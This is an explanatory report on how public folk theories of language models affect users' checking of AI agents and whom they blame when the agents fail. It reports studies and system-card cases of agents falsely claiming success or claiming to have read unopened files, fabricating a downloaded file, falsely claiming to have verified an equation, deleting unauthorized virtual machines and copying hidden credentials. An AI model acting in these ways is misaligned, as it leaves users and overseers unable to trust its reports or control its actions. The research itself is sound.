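# How public folk theories of language models affect vigilance toward AI agents and blame for their failures

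## What folk theories, agents and vigilance are

People who use software built on large language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, usually have an informal idea of what it is. Some think of it as a machine that predicts words, others as a kind of mind, a trick, or a very large store of answers. Researchers call these ideas folk theories. They matter more now that developers connect language models to tools, which let a model take actions such as editing files or sending messages. A model with tools is called an agent, and it can fail while its user is busy with something else. The user's folk theory may affect whether they notice the failure and whom they blame for it.

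A user has a downloads folder holding several hundred files with useless names. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the launch announcement for an agent aimed at people who do not program, gives sorting and renaming such a folder as an example task. The user grants access, types the request and comes back later to a message saying that the files are in order and the duplicates are gone. The user then has to decide whether to check the folder. The message may be right, but two different invoices could have had the same name and one could have overwritten the other. That would be a silent defect, meaning a fault that no error message or failed check reveals. Anthropic warns that the agent can delete local files if instructed to, and that it may misinterpret instructions.

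False reports of success are common enough that researchers have given them several names. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting them from a model's internal states, calls an agent's final report unfaithful when it claims or strongly implies that the agent did the task as required, but the record of the agent's actions does not support that conclusion. A plain report of failure counts as faithful.

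*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents claimed success in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld, a set of personal-app tasks where researchers can compare an agent's claim with the final state of a database. The figure covers only agent designs that explicitly signal completion. Because it is a share of failures rather than of all tasks, it doesn't directly estimate how often a claim of success is false. The rate was higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after little exploration, which is a problem for people who save their checking for hard tasks. The experiment had no human supervisors.

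### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers. In pre-training, developers run an enormous body of text through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the model gave the actual next token a low probability, training raises that probability by adjusting the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections. Training minimises the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the actual next token and p is the probability the model gave it. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the result is an approximation of how language continues, given what came before, rather than a table of ready-made answers.

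Developers then train the model further by fine-tuning it on example instructions paired with good responses, and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the reward may depend on human preferences or, for mathematics and code, on whether the answer is verifiably correct. These steps change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, which is why Lin rejects the picture of a neutral core with a removable filter on top. After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. The model appears to remember a conversation because surrounding software puts the earlier messages back into its input.

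The same kind of surrounding software makes an agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, and it carries over easily to the downloads folder:

1. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model produces output. It may be a tool call, for instance a command to list the files in the folder.
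3. The software runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The next output might be a command to create a subfolder, and the one after that a command to move forty documents into it.
4. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user in place of another tool call.

A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. The agent finishes with changed files on the disk and a closing message, such as Bolin's example "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The model generates this message by the same next-token process as everything before it. The basic loop doesn't check the message against the files on the disk unless one of the tool calls happens to do so.

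Tools also change what the whole system can do. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model linked to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. An accurate description of the model alone may therefore describe the agent poorly.

### Folk theories and the thermostat

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, used the term "folk theory" for explanations that people pick up from everyday experience or from each other, that a social group shares, and that are abstract enough to predict events and guide behaviour. Kempton described two folk theories of household thermostats. In the feedback theory, the thermostat automatically turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, and the furnace always runs at the same rate. In the valve theory, the dial works like a gas pedal, and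 a higher setting makes the heat come faster.

Heating engineers accept the switch theory, but many householders do not. An informant named Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, explained the valve theory in detail while insisting that he didn't know how thermostats worked. He said that if he was cold, he might turn the dial up high for a burst of hot air and turn it down after a while. Of the 12 people Kempton interviewed closely about heating, two held the valve theory in full and at least three held part of it. From these interviews, a study of Welsh households and an unpublished survey of American students, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least some of the theory.

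The evidence that valve theorists treat their thermostats differently is weaker. It consists of informants' own accounts and automatic recordings of thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey townhouses. In one house the setting changed at the times when people get up, go out or eat, while in another somebody adjusted it at least hourly whenever anyone was awake. These patterns fit the two theories, but Kempton had no interviews with these families and concedes that the constant adjustment could equally have come from a domestic quarrel over the temperature. A later study, *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, examined a year of heating records from 47 flats and classed about a quarter of the households as hardly touching the controls, which leaves little behaviour for a folk theory to guide.

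Some of Kempton's findings apply directly to AI. A wrong theory can still be useful. Valve theorists correctly expect a lower setting to use less fuel, though for the wrong reason, while one informant's husband had reasoned from the officially correct switch theory that turning the heat down at night saved nothing. A theory also doesn't determine behaviour by itself. Bill believed that a high setting would warm the house faster, but he sometimes held back because it felt sinful. He then used the dial exactly as a switch theorist would, so anyone who watched only the dial would have put him in the wrong group. During the interview he worked out a partial feedback theory to explain his parents' furnace, but seven months later he said he had forgotten it.

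Lin applies the term to language models and adds that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not who gives it, so researchers and policymakers have folk theories too. Slogans such as "stochastic parrots" began as narrow arguments and became folk theories when people started using them as complete accounts of what the systems are.

### Trust, and knowing how a thing works

A folk theory is a belief about how something works, while trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on it. The two can vary separately. One user may distrust an agent because they think it strings plausible words together, and another because they think the company behind it wants to sell something. Both could give the same answers on a trust questionnaire but watch for different problems.

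Psychologists and designers more often speak of mental models, the internal pictures of a system that people use to predict what it will do. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who thinks a computer remembers typing only after someone presses "save". This belief is enough for the novice to predict that switching it off before saving will lose the work. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes functional mental models, or knowing how to use a system, from structural ones, or knowing how and why it works inside.

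Structural knowledge seems like the better protection, and the 2012 experiment gives this some support. Sixty-two people used a music recommender for five days, and half received an extra 15 minutes of teaching on how it chose songs. This group understood the system better. Across both groups, participants whose understanding improved most were more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction.

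An experiment with a language model had the opposite result. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people to write a cover letter with a writing assistant. Half had watched a video on how to use it, and half had watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. The experimenters planted a grammatical or spelling error in two of every five suggestions. Participants who had seen the longer video wrote letters with more errors. Rismani and colleagues suspect that feeling informed made these participants too trusting, although most people in both groups said they had noticed the mistakes. Neither experiment involved an agent in the sense used in this report, since one system chose songs and the other suggested sentences. Still, an accurate explanation of how a system produces suggestions evidently does not always help people spot bad ones.

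### Vigilance, reliance, automation bias and complacency

Vigilance means checking an agent's work in a way that can reveal failures, not just feeling uneasy about it. For example, after an agent has handled a set of invoices, a user who knows how many there were can count them to see whether any are missing. Rereading the agent's closing message is not vigilance, because the message would look the same whether or not an invoice had been lost.

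Reliance means acting on a system's output. Experimenters usually measure it as agreement between a person's final answer and the system's. Heavy reliance is fine when the system is right. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence. For example, a user might see that an invoice is missing from a folder but still believe an agent's message that the folder is complete. Complacency is a failure to monitor, typically because the system has been right many times before. A complacent user wouldn't open the folder to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias more loosely, as trusting AI outputs without sufficient scrutiny, which includes complacency.

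Researchers distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person tells faulty work from sound work, from threshold, which is how much suspicion the person needs before objecting. The number of faults caught is not enough to measure sensitivity. If an agent hands over ten sound jobs and ten faulty ones and the user rejects all twenty, the user has caught every fault without telling good work from bad. A warning that AI makes mistakes could lower the threshold without changing sensitivity. People would then object more often, catching more faults but also rejecting more good work.

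### Four theories and two questions

Informal accounts of language models fall roughly into four folk theories. One person may well hold several at once, as Kempton suspected most people did with theories of how thermostats work.

The word-predictor theory is the belief that a language model only predicts likely next words. It describes each step of the computation correctly but leaves out the further training, the tools and the loop. The human-like-mind theory is the belief that a language model understands, intends or feels much as a person does. Lin accepts that models have a working understanding of many tasks but denies that they have unified beliefs, intentions or consciousness.

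The deceiver theory is the belief that the model, or the company acting through it, tries to mislead the user. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now track false claims of success. This gives the theory some support, though a false report does not by itself prove an intent to mislead. The lookup theory is the belief that a language model retrieves stored answers from a database or script. Models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, and many products add a search tool, but most output recombines patterns from many sources.

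Each of these folk theories can explain an agent's false report of "done" after a task in the downloads folder. People could see the report as a likely way for such a text to end, a colleague cutting corners, a lie, or a stock phrase that appears after every job.

The theory a person holds may affect both how well they catch an agent's failures and whom they blame afterwards. The two effects may differ because catching the lost invoice takes time, some idea of where to look, and the ability to recognise the fault. When people assign blame, they already know about the fault and argue about who intended it and who could have prevented it. A user who thinks of the agent as a careful colleague may skip the check and later blame the agent for letting them down. One who thinks of it as a word predictor may check no better, but blame themselves for relying on it or the company for selling it. These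 examples are hypothetical, and few studies have measured people's folk theories and their supervision of an agent together.

Besides the user and the machine, people can blame the developer who trained the model or the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into service. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about a chatbot rather than an agent, a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation. Lin recounts that the tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could bear separate responsibility. Members of the public who hear of the case may still blame the chatbot, or the customer for believing it.

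## What each folk theory predicts about catching failures

Before checking an agent's work, a user needs some idea of what could have gone wrong, which a folk theory can supply. All four theories are partly right about language models, so each should prepare the people who hold it for only some failures.

These predictions rest more on argument than on experiments with users. The relevant philosophy and psychology began with chess computers and conversations between people. The evidence on agents concerns their failures rather than their users.

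### Lin's four distinctions and six misconceptions

Lin traces common mistakes about language models to four distinctions that people fail to make:

- A model's original training is different from the finished product, which adds fine-tuning, instructions and often tools.
- A model learns a whole range of possible continuations, each with its own probability, but a user sees only one of them.
- Information may sit in the model's weights, in its current input, or in outside storage such as logs and user profiles.
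- Competence at a task is different from agency, which for Lin involves beliefs, desires and intentions.

The six misconceptions each start from something true and then blur at least one of these distinctions.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What people blur | Resulting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models just predict the next word | Their training begins with next-token prediction | Training and product | Dismissing what a system can do with tools |
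| Models give the average of the internet | They learn a distribution from a huge body of text | The distribution and one sample | Assuming that bland output is inevitable |
| Models only memorise their training data | They reproduce some passages word for word | Kinds of memory | Treating every output as copied text |
| Models remember everything about a user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, but a product may store data separately | Kinds of memory | Trusting apparent learning from chats, or assuming that nothing persists |
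| Fine-tuning is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | Training and product | Assuming that developers can undo fine-tuning at no cost |
| Models think like people, or understand nothing | They handle many tasks without a human-like mind | Competence and agency | Crediting models with beliefs, or dismissing their abilities |

The word-predictor, lookup and human-like-mind theories all fit in this table. The deceiver theory doesn't, probably because it is a belief about motives and Lin was classifying beliefs about how models work. Because the taxonomy is a conceptual analysis, it explains how a wrong belief could lead to a mistake but doesn't measure how often users make that mistake or what they miss as a result.

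### The word-predictor theory

The best argument for the word-predictor theory is that it correctly describes every step a model takes. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a paper on how language models handle causal structure in text, calls next-token prediction "astonishingly simple". How well a model predicts depends in an almost law-like way on its number of parameters and the amount of text and computing power used to train it. A defender of the theory can therefore explain much of the progress in language models without mentioning thought or intention.

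Someone who holds this theory should expect invented facts, because a likely continuation need not be true. A reference to a nonexistent article, for example, can have a plausible title and date. This expectation is still useful with recent models. OpenAI's 2026 system card (a developer's safety report) for the GPT-5.6 models describes a test on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors than the earlier GPT-5.5. OpenAI chose these conversations because they tend to provoke mistakes, so the result doesn't give the error rate in ordinary use.

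The same user may be less ready for an agent that keeps pursuing a goal by whatever means its tools allow. The system card describes two such cases from OpenAI's staff. In one, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the agent couldn't find those names where it looked, it picked three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. In the other, a user asked the agent to keep a job running on a remote machine. When the job couldn't read its files, the agent searched hidden stores of login credentials, copied some to the remote machine and restarted the job.

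A user watching for false statements would have found little to object to in either case until the damage was done. A command to delete a machine isn't true or false. The damage came from the agent's loop of tool calls. Lin explains that next-token prediction inside such a loop can work as a policy, a way of choosing actions in response to circumstances.

A careful defender of the word-predictor theory could reply that none of this contradicts it. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks, the next command a persistent worker would type becomes a likely continuation. This reply is fair, but it relies on the later training and the tools, which are missing from the claim that a model "only" predicts words. The explanation is also much easier to give after the incident than before it.

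Predicting a machine from its design was difficult before language models existed. The philosopher Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three stances that a person can take towards a chess-playing computer. A person taking the design stance works out the computer's next move from its program, assuming that every part does its job. Someone taking the physical stance uses the computer's physical condition and the laws of nature, for instance to predict that it won't run when flooded. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the computer as having information and goals, and works out the most rational move. Researchers have since built on these stances to make videos presenting a language model as a machine, a tool or a companion.

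Even in 1971, the best chess computers were too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, that is, from knowledge of how they were built. An opponent's best hope of beating one was to treat it rather like an intelligent player. Dennett remarked that anyone could refuse to do so and "accept its checkmates". People who see a language model as a word predictor take the design stance while knowing only one thing about the design. That is enough to warn them that a model may make up facts, but it doesn't help them much in guessing what an agent will try after its fortieth tool call.

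### The human-like-mind theory

Dennett's argument is also the strongest case for treating an agent as something with a mind, because doing so often gives better predictions. A user who asked what a very determined assistant would do about a job that couldn't read its files might have foreseen the search for credentials.

But a person can take the intentional stance without believing that the machine has a human-like mind. Dennett claimed only that a person could predict the chess computer's moves by ascribing beliefs to it, not that it really had them. The same person could switch to the design stance to improve the program and to the physical stance to repair the hardware. People who believe that the machine has a human-like mind may find it harder to switch, and they are likely to expect other human traits, such as common sense about what not to do without asking.

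When the agent couldn't find three virtual machines, it deleted three others, where a human assistant would normally have asked first. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness to complete the task and a tendency to treat actions as allowed unless the user has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited them. So someone who thinks of the agent as a keen colleague may rightly expect it to persist, but also rely on unspoken limits that it doesn't observe.

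People also tend to make excuses for a mind they assume to be rational. Dennett observed that when a prediction based on that assumption fails, we first suppose that the other person didn't hear or didn't know something, and only later question their rationality. A user who finds an invoice missing might similarly conclude that the agent never saw it. That conclusion could be true, but it could also stop the user from asking whether the agent overwrote the invoice and has been doing the same to other files.

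Apologies can also mislead people who think of an agent as a colleague. A colleague's apology for losing a document is some evidence that they will be more careful next time. An agent's apology does not change its weights, so a new session starts without the user's correction unless the product has stored it. Lin recommends asking where a product stores information and how it reuses it, which is a better guide to future behaviour than the agent's apology.

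An agent's account of its own reasons can be incomplete too. OpenAI tests whether an automated monitor can tell what influenced a model's answer by reading its chain of thought, the text it produces before answering. In health questions where the patient had already suggested a diagnosis, GPT-5.5 often mentioned the suggestion but then presented its conclusion as based on the clinical evidence alone. GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about the patient's influence, but less open than GPT-5.5 about the influence of a user's suggested answer on a set of moral questions. The monitor was another model, and the questions were closer to chatbot use than to agent work. Even so, an agent's explanation of why it moved a file may not cover everything that led to the move.

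### The deceiver theory

People who suspect language models of deceiving them can point to the developers' own reports. In one case from OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. According to the company's monitoring, the model knew that it had not. When challenged, it found that the script had inserted the known answer rather than calculating it.

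Agents can also deceive users without being asked to. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents harmless instructions for tasks they could not complete. The agents often guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source of information without saying so. Several models created a file on the user's machine and passed it off as one they had downloaded.

The version of the theory that blames the company also has some support. In a September 2026 report on its Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often complies when a deployer uses the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to tell it to assert things it knows to be false. So a customer talking to a company's assistant could be right to suspect the company.

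The evidence for a hidden plan is much weaker. OpenAI grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, reserving 4 for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and it had not observed GPT-5.6 Sol taking any such actions. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-term strategic deception. Both companies are assessing their own products, so people convinced of the deceiver theory may discount these statements, but the same companies also volunteered the embarrassing cases.

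A user who expects lies will pay attention to motive and may neglect ordinary mistakes. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. It distinguishes vigilance towards the source, which means asking whether the speaker is competent and benevolent, from vigilance towards the content, which means asking whether the message is believable, whoever it comes from.

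Sperber and colleagues thought deception was a bigger danger than error in human communication, because other people are mistaken no more often than we are but may have reasons to mislead us. This reasoning doesn't carry over well to agents. An agent may write excellent code and then lose track of which files it has opened, so its user can't assume that it makes mistakes about as often as a person would. An agent's competence therefore deserves at least as much attention as its motives.

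*Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports claims that Claude deliberately damages users' work, along with Anthropic's denial. It also reports Anthropic's own test results, in which Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. An agent can give up early without intending harm. A user preoccupied with sabotage might look for hostility in the agent's wording and never check whether it ran the experiment.

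Looking for signs of dishonesty is also a poor method. Sperber and colleagues review research showing that even trained people struggle to detect lies from behaviour, including when the liars are three-year-olds. With an agent, users have no face to watch, and its chain of thought, where they can see it, may not reveal the dishonesty either. OpenAI examined cases that its monitor had missed in tests where tools were unavailable, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol had often treated the fault as temporary or planned to be transparent about it. Only the final response was misleading, in that it might present unverified work as complete.

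Users can check the content of a report without judging the agent's motives. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people do some of this automatically, because understanding a message brings related beliefs to mind, which makes contradictions noticeable. Suppose a user remembers having 214 invoices and the agent reports filing 212. If the user considers the agent unreliable, they will reject its figure. If they consider it authoritative and aren't sure of their own count, they will probably revise their count, and nobody will look for the two missing invoices. If they are confident in both the agent and their memory, they have to reconsider one of them. A user who never knew the number can't notice the discrepancy this way.

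Unlike the listener in most conversations, the user of an agent can often check its claims by inspecting its work directly. This requires neither trusting nor distrusting the agent. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but still watch where they are going.

### The lookup theory

The lookup theory fits products with a search tool quite well, and the search can greatly affect accuracy. Lin cites a test in which adding retrieved text to the prompt improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%. It makes sense to ask of such a system whether the source was current and whether the search found the right document.

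People who think a language model looks up its answers expect missing information to leave a visible gap, as when a database search for an unrecorded invoice returns nothing. But a language model can fill the gap with something plausible. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, some agents that couldn't download a file made one instead, which is what these people would least expect. People who think of the model as a word predictor are better prepared to catch this kind of failure.

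Gaps in an agent's work can also be hard to see. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents and compared their final reports with records of what they had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, or a little over half of all runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs where they overclaimed as in runs where they covered every file. A user who expects missing information to show up as a blank could easily take such a report as proof of a complete review.

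The theory can also misdirect institutions. Lin examined publishers' AI policies and found that two publishers, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, warn authors about large chunks of text reproduced from existing sources. Lin considers the warning legitimate but thinks it reinforces a picture of the model as a lookup table. It draws attention away from more common problems, such as uncredited paraphrase or a borrowed argument, which an editor comparing strings of words wouldn't find.

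### Suspicion and discernment

Psychologists commonly use signal detection theory to measure sensitivity and threshold separately. The theory assumes that each of an agent's actions arouses some suspicion in the person checking it, and that the person objects whenever their suspicion passes the threshold. Faulty actions arouse more suspicion on average, but some arouse less than some correct actions do.

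Two proportions are needed to work out what the person is doing. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty actions they object to. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound actions they object to. Sensitivity, written d′, and the threshold, c, are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person objects to faulty and sound actions equally often. A positive c means they object only when they are very suspicious, and a negative c means they object readily. The formulas assume suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for both kinds of action.

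Take an invented case in which an agent performs 100 actions, 10 of them faulty, under three different users.

| User | H | F | Faults caught, on average | False alarms, on average | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 9 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.31 | 8.5 | 28 | 1.53 | −0.27 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 9 | 2.32 | 0.12 |

For user A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.53. For user B, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.31) is −0.50, which gives almost the same d′. B catches more faults than A but is no more discerning. B's lower threshold leads to 2.5 more catches and about 19 more false alarms.

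B raises between seven and eight extra false alarms for each extra fault caught, so B's approach is still better if missing a fault does more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed fault is likely to do that much harm if it deletes research data, but unlikely to if it only gives a folder a bad name.

A general belief that agents lie would probably turn an A into a B. To become a C, a person needs better evidence about the particular fault. The word-predictor theory might lead a user to that evidence for invented references, by prompting them to look each one up, without helping them notice that an agent has acted on the wrong machine. Because the sensitivity of a person or a theory can vary with the kind of fault, a study that tests only one kind could make either look better or worse than it is overall.

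The way people organise the work can matter more than what they think of the model. Lin describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a follow-up, doctors and the AI assessed each case independently before the AI combined their assessments, and the doctors' accuracy reached 82% to 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. Both trials tested diagnosis, not supervision of an agent, and neither reported d′. They do suggest that forming a judgement before seeing the machine's is one way to move towards C.

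### When a check is worth making

Checking takes time, and nobody can check everything. Sperber and colleagues say that whether it pays to be vigilant about other people's competence depends on the cost and reliability of the vigilance. A simple rule makes this more exact. A check is worth making when

(believed chance of failure) × (chance the check reveals it) × (loss avoided) > cost of the check

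Suppose a user thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent has lost an invoice. Counting the files would reveal the loss 90% of the time, and finding it in time would save $300. The check is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × $300, or $5.40, so the user should count the files if this takes a couple of minutes and their time isn't unusually expensive. Rereading the agent's closing message is worth almost nothing, even to a user who believes that the agent fails half the time, because it would almost never reveal a lost invoice.

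The most obvious effect of folk theories is to change how likely users think an agent is to fail. The deceiver theory should raise this estimate for nearly everything. The word-predictor theory should raise it for facts, figures and claims of completion, but perhaps not for actions. Users who hold the human-like-mind theory may lower it when the agent writes like a conscientious colleague, and those who hold the lookup theory may lower it as soon as they see any answer.

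The actual chance of failure also keeps changing. When OpenAI simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But in simulated coding sessions, it more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, though these were still rare. OpenAI later reported about half as many higher-severity flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A user who formed a low opinion of agents in the summer may therefore be checking too much by winter, at least for cheating.

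Whether a check reveals the fault depends on which check the user chooses. Word-predictor theorists are inclined to compare statements with sources, which works for invented facts. Someone who sees the agent as a mind will naturally ask it whether everything went well. That can work if the question prompts the agent to run a real test, as it did with the equation, but a reassuring reply alone reveals little. Lookup theorists look for blanks. Suspicion might lead one deceiver theorist to inspect the files and another to study the agent's tone.

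The user's skill also limits this term, whatever they believe. OpenAI advises people to supervise GPT-5.6 when it works as a coding agent, particularly over long sessions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* objects that users who can't tell a merge from a rebase, two ways of combining changes to code, probably won't notice the agent overstepping until it has done the damage. Even if these users worry about silent defects, they may not be able to detect them.

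The third term, the loss avoided, depends partly on how much the user thinks is at stake. Some evidence from human communication suggests that this affects how critically people evaluate a message. Sperber and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. The effect disappeared in a later experiment with statements like "Patrick is a good father", which people might care to know were false. A user who thinks that an agent only produces words, or only looks things up, may similarly underestimate what a mistake could lead to. Deceiver theorists are more likely to imagine serious harm. Those who see a human-like mind may count on the agent to admit its mistakes and fix them.

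How much loss a check prevents also depends on when it happens. After GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines, it acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them might be gone. Checking the list of names before the deletion could have prevented any loss, while inspecting the machines afterward could reveal it but not necessarily undo it.

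## Interview and field studies of feeds and recommender systems

Researchers were studying folk theories of algorithms years before ChatGPT, mostly by asking people about their social media feeds. A feed is the stream of posts people see when they open Facebook or TikTok. Software picks and ranks the posts, and the companies explain little about how. Recommender systems do much the same with songs, films or products.

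These studies concern beliefs about feeds and recommenders, not chatbots or agents. Most consist of interviews with a few dozen people, and their evidence about behaviour is mostly self-reported. The older ones describe versions of Facebook and Twitter that no longer exist. The studies are still useful because they show how people work out, with little help, what hidden software is doing.

### The posts that Facebook left out

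Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Twenty-five (62.5%) didn't know that Facebook filtered their feed. These participants expected to see a public post shared by an imaginary friend the interviewers described. They thought they missed posts only because they scrolled too fast or didn't visit often enough.

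The researchers then showed everyone a display with all their friends' posts in one column and the posts that had reached their feed in another. Eleven of the 25 found they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven had assumed that friends whose posts never appeared simply didn't post, and a few thought the friends had left Facebook. Some had drawn conclusions about the friendship itself, including one who had "always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person". People who didn't know about the filter had held their friends responsible for its effects.

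The other 15 participants already knew about the filter. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that there were too many posts to show them all. The aware participants used Facebook more actively, opening it about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the unaware group, and all of them had adjusted their feed settings at some point. They hadn't been on Facebook noticeably longer than the unaware group, and Facebook didn't hide a noticeably larger share of their friends' posts.

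Eslami and colleagues conclude that people need to engage actively with a feed, not just see it, to discover the algorithm. The evidence from settings is ambiguous, since people who already know about a filter have more reason to adjust it. The seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group are a better example. All of them knew about the filter, and Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached, which other users could not see.

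The figure of 62.5% is a poor estimate of how many Facebook users were unaware even in 2015. Bucher (2016), in *The algorithmic imaginary*, contrasts it with Rader and Gray's survey of 464 users, in which 75% didn't think they saw everything their friends posted and 8% thought they did. Asking the question outright may have made some respondents suspicious, but the gap is large. By 2021 awareness was probably much more common. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, followed 25 LGBTQ+ social media users for seven weeks and found that all of them knew algorithms were involved, though this group had unusual reasons to care who saw their posts.

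People who know that a feed is filtered still have to guess how the filter works. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) reports 10 folk theories collected from 40 Facebook users. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories” about how it works* lists several of them. In the Control Panel Theory, a user stops seeing horoscopes because they once hid one. In the OC (original content) Theory, a photo that the user uploads reaches more people than one shared from another page. In the Theory of Loud and Quiet Friends, the filter stops people who post constantly from crowding out everyone else's posts. A user could consistently hold all three theories, since they could all be true of the same feed.

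Forty interviews can show which theories exist but not how common they are. In a larger study, *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) asked 3,375 people for metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds, used the answers of another 1,547 to group the metaphors into folk theories, and repeated the grouping with 1,597 more. Metaphors are quick to collect, but they may reveal how people feel about a feed better than how they think it works.

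### How a folk theory forms

People usually start theorising when something surprises them. Bucher searched Twitter from October 2014 to June 2015 for personal remarks about Facebook's algorithm, then emailed questions to 25 of the people who had posted them. Kayla, a student, had once posted about being broke and single, and had recently looked at nursery decorations for a baby shower gift. Facebook then recommended dating apps and pregnancy apps side by side. Lena, who had moved from rural Texas to New York, kept seeing conservative news and suggestions to contact her ex-boyfriend.

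Bucher uses the term "algorithmic imaginary" for how people imagine and experience algorithms and what those ideas make possible. Participants generally noticed the algorithm when it seemed to break down. This is partly because Bucher found them through their tweets, and people rarely tweet about an algorithm when they have had no problems with it.

DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, traced what happens next. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 in and around an American university about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. One was a student from India who wanted to show friends at home what life in America was like. The student's account has four steps:

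1. **Surprise.** The student's photos on Instagram got little attention.
2. **Explanation.** While searching for news of a soccer tournament, the student noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags, and inferred that hashtags also decided who saw a photo.
3. **Test.** The student added hashtags to new photos. These got more attention, including from the people the student wanted to reach.
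4. **Change of behaviour.** Hashtags became the student's regular strategy.

The test was weak, because the later photos may have been better or the student may have had more followers by then. DeVito and colleagues call such a theory "good enough" because it served the student's purpose whether or not it was correct. People also kept the valve theory of thermostats partly because it was useful.

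Other participants built their theories from several sources. Eighty-nine percent drew on what they had seen on the platform, and half combined this with information from friends or the media. One woman suspected that likes and comments affected her Facebook feed, because strangers' posts appeared after a friend had commented on them. She became confident when her boyfriend said he had read the same thing on Reddit. Such agreement is weak support when the source is also guessing, as many people on Reddit are.

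The researchers then tested how firmly people held their theories. Participants arranged cards showing the factors they thought determined who saw their posts, and received extra cards with factors from earlier research. DeVito and colleagues classed 17 of the 28 theories as malleable and 8 as rigid, and couldn't classify the other 3. One participant, who claimed to understand 10% to 20% of Facebook's feed, tripled the number of factors in the arrangement. Another rejected every new card and insisted on trusting personal observation. People with rigid theories tended to rely on their own observations, with little outside influence.

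Some participants may have used the new cards only because an interviewer handed them over. If so, folk theories are harder to change than these figures suggest. Participants may also have formed some of their theories during the exercise, as Kempton's informant Bill did when he worked out a new theory of his parents' furnace during an interview.

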